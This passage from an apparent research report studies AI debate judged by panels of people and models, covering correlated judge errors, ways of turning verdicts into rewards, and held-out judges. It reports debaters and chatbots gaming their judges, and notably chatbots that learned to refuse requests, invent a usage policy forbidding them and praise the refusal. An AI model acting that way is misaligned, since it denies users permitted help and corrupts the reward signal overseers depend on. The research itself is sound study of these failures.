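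The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best model alone was right 71.8% of the time. A simulation of independent judges with the same error rates reached about 94%, and more sophisticated ways of combining the panel's votes closed at most 11% of that gap. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, but less than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli's corresponding figure for people was 5.79 effective votes, so human errors probably overlap less than the models' errors do.

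The jury theorem doesn't apply directly when a debater faces one randomly drawn judge, because the judges don't vote. Their overlapping errors still matter, though, as the comparison of court rulings and padding showed.

Designers can also create variety by giving one model several personas. In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024), AI jurors read debates about which of two chatbot answers was better. A single juror agreed with human verdicts 72.5% of the time, five jurors 81.3%, and five jurors with personas such as an ethics professor or a business owner 85.1%. All the jurors were GPT-4 Turbo, so the gain from adding jurors is hard to reconcile with Kohli's results. A judge who read no debate also agreed with human verdicts 72.5% of the time, so part of the gain may come from the debate itself.

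The personas added 5.7 points on subjective tasks such as writing and ethics, but only 0.5 on objective ones such as maths. They seem to change what a judge values more than which factual mistakes it makes. A pool of personas would therefore give a debater less reason to appeal to the majority, but would probably leave most of the weaknesses the judges share.

### Panels whose members start from different beliefs

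In 2026 experiments on panels, Carro and colleagues collected verdicts from 507 people and more than 75,000 verdicts from AI models. The questions covered ten developments in science and technology, including supersonic aircraft and black-hole images. About half of the judges started from a false belief, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The people already held their beliefs, but the researchers gave the models theirs, mostly through a prompt. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which had no information about the judges' beliefs. Each debater made three speeches of up to 100 words.

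The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each stage. Every judge in a uniform panel was Claude Sonnet 4, while the varied panels used five models with demographic personas.

| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 | – |
| Three people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 | – |
| Small groups of people, discussion | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
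| One person with two models, discussion (person's answers) | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
| Three uniform models, majority vote | 50.5 | 53.8 | – |
| Seven uniform models, majority vote | 52.5 | 56.3 | – |
| Three uniform models, weighted vote | 52.5 | 55.3 | – |
| Seven uniform models, weighted vote | 63.1 | 62.1 | – |
| Three uniform models, discussion | 51.1 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| Seven uniform models, discussion | 50.5 | 50.9 | 48.1 |
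| Three varied models, discussion | 59.9 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Seven varied models, discussion | 61.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 |
| Three uniform models, forced consensus | 50.8 | 49.0 | 44.0 |

Only four of the changes from one stage to the next were statistically significant: the two gains from human voting, the gain from discussion in varied seven-judge panels, and the loss from forced consensus. Seven model judges did no better than three under any rule.

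The human voters never met, and the researchers sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. Individually, 19.9% switched to the right answer and 6.9% switched away from it, a net gain of 13 points. Majority voting raised the gain to 19.4 points, about what the jury theorem predicts. If three independent judges each improve from 45.4% to 58.4% accuracy, the accuracy of their majority vote improves from 43.1% to 62.4%.

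The make-up of a group still mattered after the debate. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 83.3% in groups where most members started with a true belief, and from 19.4% to 41.7% in groups where most started with a false one. A debater defending the truth therefore still lost most debates judged by groups with a false-belief majority. There were only 36 groups of each kind, but the difference is large.

Discussion among uniform models mainly produced conformity. In three-judge panels, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, minority judges changed 53.8% of the time and majority judges 5.1%. Without forced consensus, minority judges who were right switched to the wrong answer more often (25.8%) than those who were wrong switched to the right one (17.7%). In varied seven-judge panels the pattern reversed,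 with 11.1% switching to the wrong answer and 27.8% to the right one.

Most of the harm from forced consensus occurred in panels with a true-belief majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Carro and colleagues counted panels that couldn't agree as wrong. These made up 4.1% of all panels, so they may account for much of the overall 4.9-point drop in accuracy.

If judges talk before they vote, a debater who has won over the majority may also get some of the minority's votes without persuading those judges directly. Discussion in a uniform panel should therefore give debaters more reason to appeal to the majority, although no experiment has trained debaters this way.

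Debate also changed the accuracy gap between types of judge. Among people judging alone, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% for those with a false starting belief and from 61.7% to 70.2% for the others, though neither change was significant by itself. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to move further towards whichever belief it had received. Its accuracy fell to 8% with a false belief and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true one. Other models differed; for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

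The weight *w*(1 − *w*) given earlier implies that a debater would learn little from judges with such fixed views. After debate, the weight averages about 0.07 for the two types of Claude judge, compared with 0.23 for the two types of people. A pool of firmly committed models can therefore look varied and still provide less than a third of the training signal that a pool of people would.

With human judges, weighting votes by confidence did slightly better than a simple vote, but the difference was two groups out of 72, and the gain from debate was the same with either method. More confident people were right more often. Those who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 after a debate were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the whole sample.

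A persuader can raise confidence without improving accuracy. A single adviser raised people's average confidence from 57.4 to 73.4, while their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. If votes were weighted by confidence, a debater would have a reason to make its existing supporters more certain. Model judges' confidence was also a poor guide to the truth. Agreeing with the implanted belief added 10.0 points to their confidence, while being right added only 3.5.

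In its agenda on human supervision, AISI lists as an open question whether developers could align models better by giving confident ratings more weight, discounting badly calibrated raters, pooling several people's ratings, or letting raters talk before they rate. It also asks whether giving raters more time is worth getting less training data. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that pooling helps people and that discussion adds little. However, their experiments measured only the accuracy of verdicts, while AISI's questions are about the trained model.

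Carro and colleagues didn't train the debaters in these experiments. Their varied panels mixed both models and personas, so either kind of variety could explain the panels' advantage. They also didn't test voting with varied panels, where the jury theorem would predict the largest benefit.

### Changing how verdicts become rewards

A designer who can't choose the judges can still choose how to turn their verdicts into reward. The table shows three alternative ways of doing this with the 60/40 pool. It also includes an appeal to a weakness that both types of judge share, which wins 66% of debates with each type.

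| | Average over the pool | Equal weight for each type | Worst-served type | An A judge and a B judge must both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority appeal | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Hedged appeal | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| General argument | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Shared weakness | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

All three alternatives penalise the majority appeal. None of them helps against the shared weakness, because it has no badly served type.

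Reweighting makes the most difference in lopsided pools. With 80% A judges, the majority appeal averages 0.70 and is better than the hedged appeal or the general argument, but giving the two groups equal weight lowers its average to 0.55. Reweighting also makes training noisier. If B judges are 10% of the pool and their verdicts supply half of the reward, each B verdict counts nine times as much as an A verdict, and a thousand verdicts carry about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. Drawing B judges more often avoids this noise if enough of them are available. Giving B judges more than 70% of the weight is too much, because an equally good appeal to B judges then becomes better than the general argument.

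**Rewarding debaters according to the worst-served type of judge**, or maximin, makes the number of judges of each type irrelevant. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies this idea to chatbots, with weights that adapt during training to favour the group the model serves worst. The method also includes the group's identity in the model's input. A debate designer would have to leave this out, because it would let debaters tailor their appeals to the judge's type.

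The designer needs to know or infer which judges belong to which type. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) infers the groups from the data and reports that training for the worst group did better than standard training.

The main danger of maximin is that it gives a mistaken minority a veto. Suppose 5% of the judges wrongly believe that the city has no buses to spare. They accept the general argument about bus lanes 25% of the time and the hedged appeal 40% of the time, while the other judges respond as before. The average still favours the general argument, by 0.63 to 0.61, but maximin favours the hedged appeal, by 0.40 to 0.25, so 5% of the judges determine what debaters learn to say. The veto would matter less if the debater could correct the mistake by showing these judges the bus timetable.

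Maximin also means that debate is no longer a zero-sum game. Each debater's reward is its win rate with the judge type least favourable to it, so one debater's reward is 1 minus the other's highest win rate. With the majority appeal, the rewards are 0.30 and 0.20. The total is 1 minus the gap between either debater's highest and lowest win rates, so the debaters together earn more when the types agree. This could encourage arguments that bring the judges into agreement, but the earlier theorems about debaters reaching a stable mixture may no longer hold.

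The effect of **requiring agreement** depends on how a split between the judges is scored. If a split counts as half a win for each side, a debater's average reward is (*w*ₐ + *w*ᵦ)/2, where *w*ₐ and *w*ᵦ are its win rates with the two types of judge. This is the same as weighting the two types equally, but it takes twice as many judges. The rule differs from equal weighting only if a split counts as a loss for both sides, as in the table. With the general argument, judges voting independently would split in about 45% of debates, and those debates would have no winner.

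The mistaken minority can block a win here too. If one of the judges who doubt the buses must also agree, the general argument wins 11% of debates and the hedged appeal wins 15%.

A milder option is to ignore the cases on which judges disagree most. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Judging the Judges*, using two AI judges to train a small language model to answer medical questions. The model scored 0.296 and 0.338 on a health benchmark when trained on each judge alone, and 0.307 when trained on the judges' average score. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers with the largest disagreements raised the score to 0.347. The experiment didn't involve debate, and the method can't detect a mistake that both judges make, because it causes no disagreement.

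### Changing the judges during training

A designer could also replace judges during training, so that a debater can't keep exploiting one judge's quirks. *AgentTune* does a limited version of this by changing the judge's prompt on every call.

How often to replace the judges depends on how fast the debater learns. In the earlier pool of ten judges, exploiting one judge's weakness for court rulings added 4 points to the debater's win rate, and padding added 10. As a rough guide, detecting a 4-point advantage takes about 1,250 debates with each style of argument, and detecting a 10-point advantage takes about 200. Replacing the judges every few hundred debates would mostly keep the debater from learning to exploit the weakness for court rulings, but it would still learn to pad.

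Fixed rules can help with weaknesses that remain when the judges change. *AgentTune* caps an answer's score at 0.2 if the answer shares no vocabulary with the documents the agent retrieved, whatever score the judge gives. The word limit in Kenton and colleagues' experiment worked similarly.

Frequent replacement requires a steady supply of judges, and test scores are an unreliable way to pick them. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward model that scored 86.4% on a standard test of judging. The model trained on its scores averaged 59.7% on other tasks, the worst result in the comparison, while the paper's own method averaged 69.3%. Changing judges also makes progress harder to measure, since a debater's win rate can rise because the new judges are easier to persuade.

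Variety in the pool probably helps more at the start of training than later, because by the time new judges are added, the debater may have stopped trying alternatives to an appeal it adopted early.

### Testing on a held-out judge

A held-out judge can show whether a debater's success depends on the judges it trained with. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports such a check on an AI research agent. The improved prompt raised the agent's score by 0.069 with the original judges and by 0.129 with Claude Opus 4.8, a judge from a different model family. The gain therefore didn't come from quirks of the original judges' model family, although the check covered only 12 tasks.

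A held-out judge can also miss judge hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained chatbots against small AI judges and then scored them with a larger one, gpt-oss-120b. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the larger judge's scores fell during training, which exposed the hacking.

When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the larger judge's scores stayed high, but the chatbots had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. The larger judge wasn't fully independent, because it had supplied the labels for training the small judges. But refusing this way also worked on GPT-4.1, which hadn't supplied any of those labels. A small Llama model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

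Tricks learned against stronger judges may be the hardest to catch. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), tricks that worked on two larger judges from one model family also partly fooled a Llama judge, while tricks learned against the smallest judge hardly fooled it.

A table of win rates tells the strategies apart better than a single held-out score. Researchers could train a debater on judges of types A and B and keep a third type, C, for testing. They would group the debater's speeches by the kind of argument and measure how often each kind wins against the same frozen opponent. On questions with known answers, they would also have a debater use the same device for the wrong answer. These invented percentages show the pattern that each strategy would leave:

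| | Type A | Type B | Type C (held out) | Type C, same device used for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority appeal | 80 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Hedged appeal | 62 | 62 | 45 | 45 |
| Shared weakness | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| General argument | 65 | 65 | 63 | 35 |

The majority appeal can be identified by the difference between its win rates with A and B judges. The hedged appeal does well with both but worse with C judges, because the debater never learned to include anything for them. Adding a clause written for C should restore its win rate. Only the last column distinguishes the general argument from the shared weakness. For comparison, a debater trained only on A judges should rely mostly on speeches that fit the first row.

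The test works only if C differs from the other types. If C judges favor the same things as A judges, the majority appeal will seem to carry over. Holding out each type in turn reduces this risk, but takes three training runs instead of one. About 60 debates per cell are enough to distinguish 45% from 63%, but distinguishing 62% from 65% takes about 2,000.

Judges' reasons would make the table easier to interpret. *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues) recommends storing each verdict with the judge's explanation and expertise, the transcript and the evidence. If A and B judges cite the same sentence as their reason, the argument is probably general or exploits a weakness they share. If they cite different clauses, it is probably a hedge. People don't always know what persuaded them, so researchers should check these reasons by deleting the cited sentence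 or clause, as described earlier.
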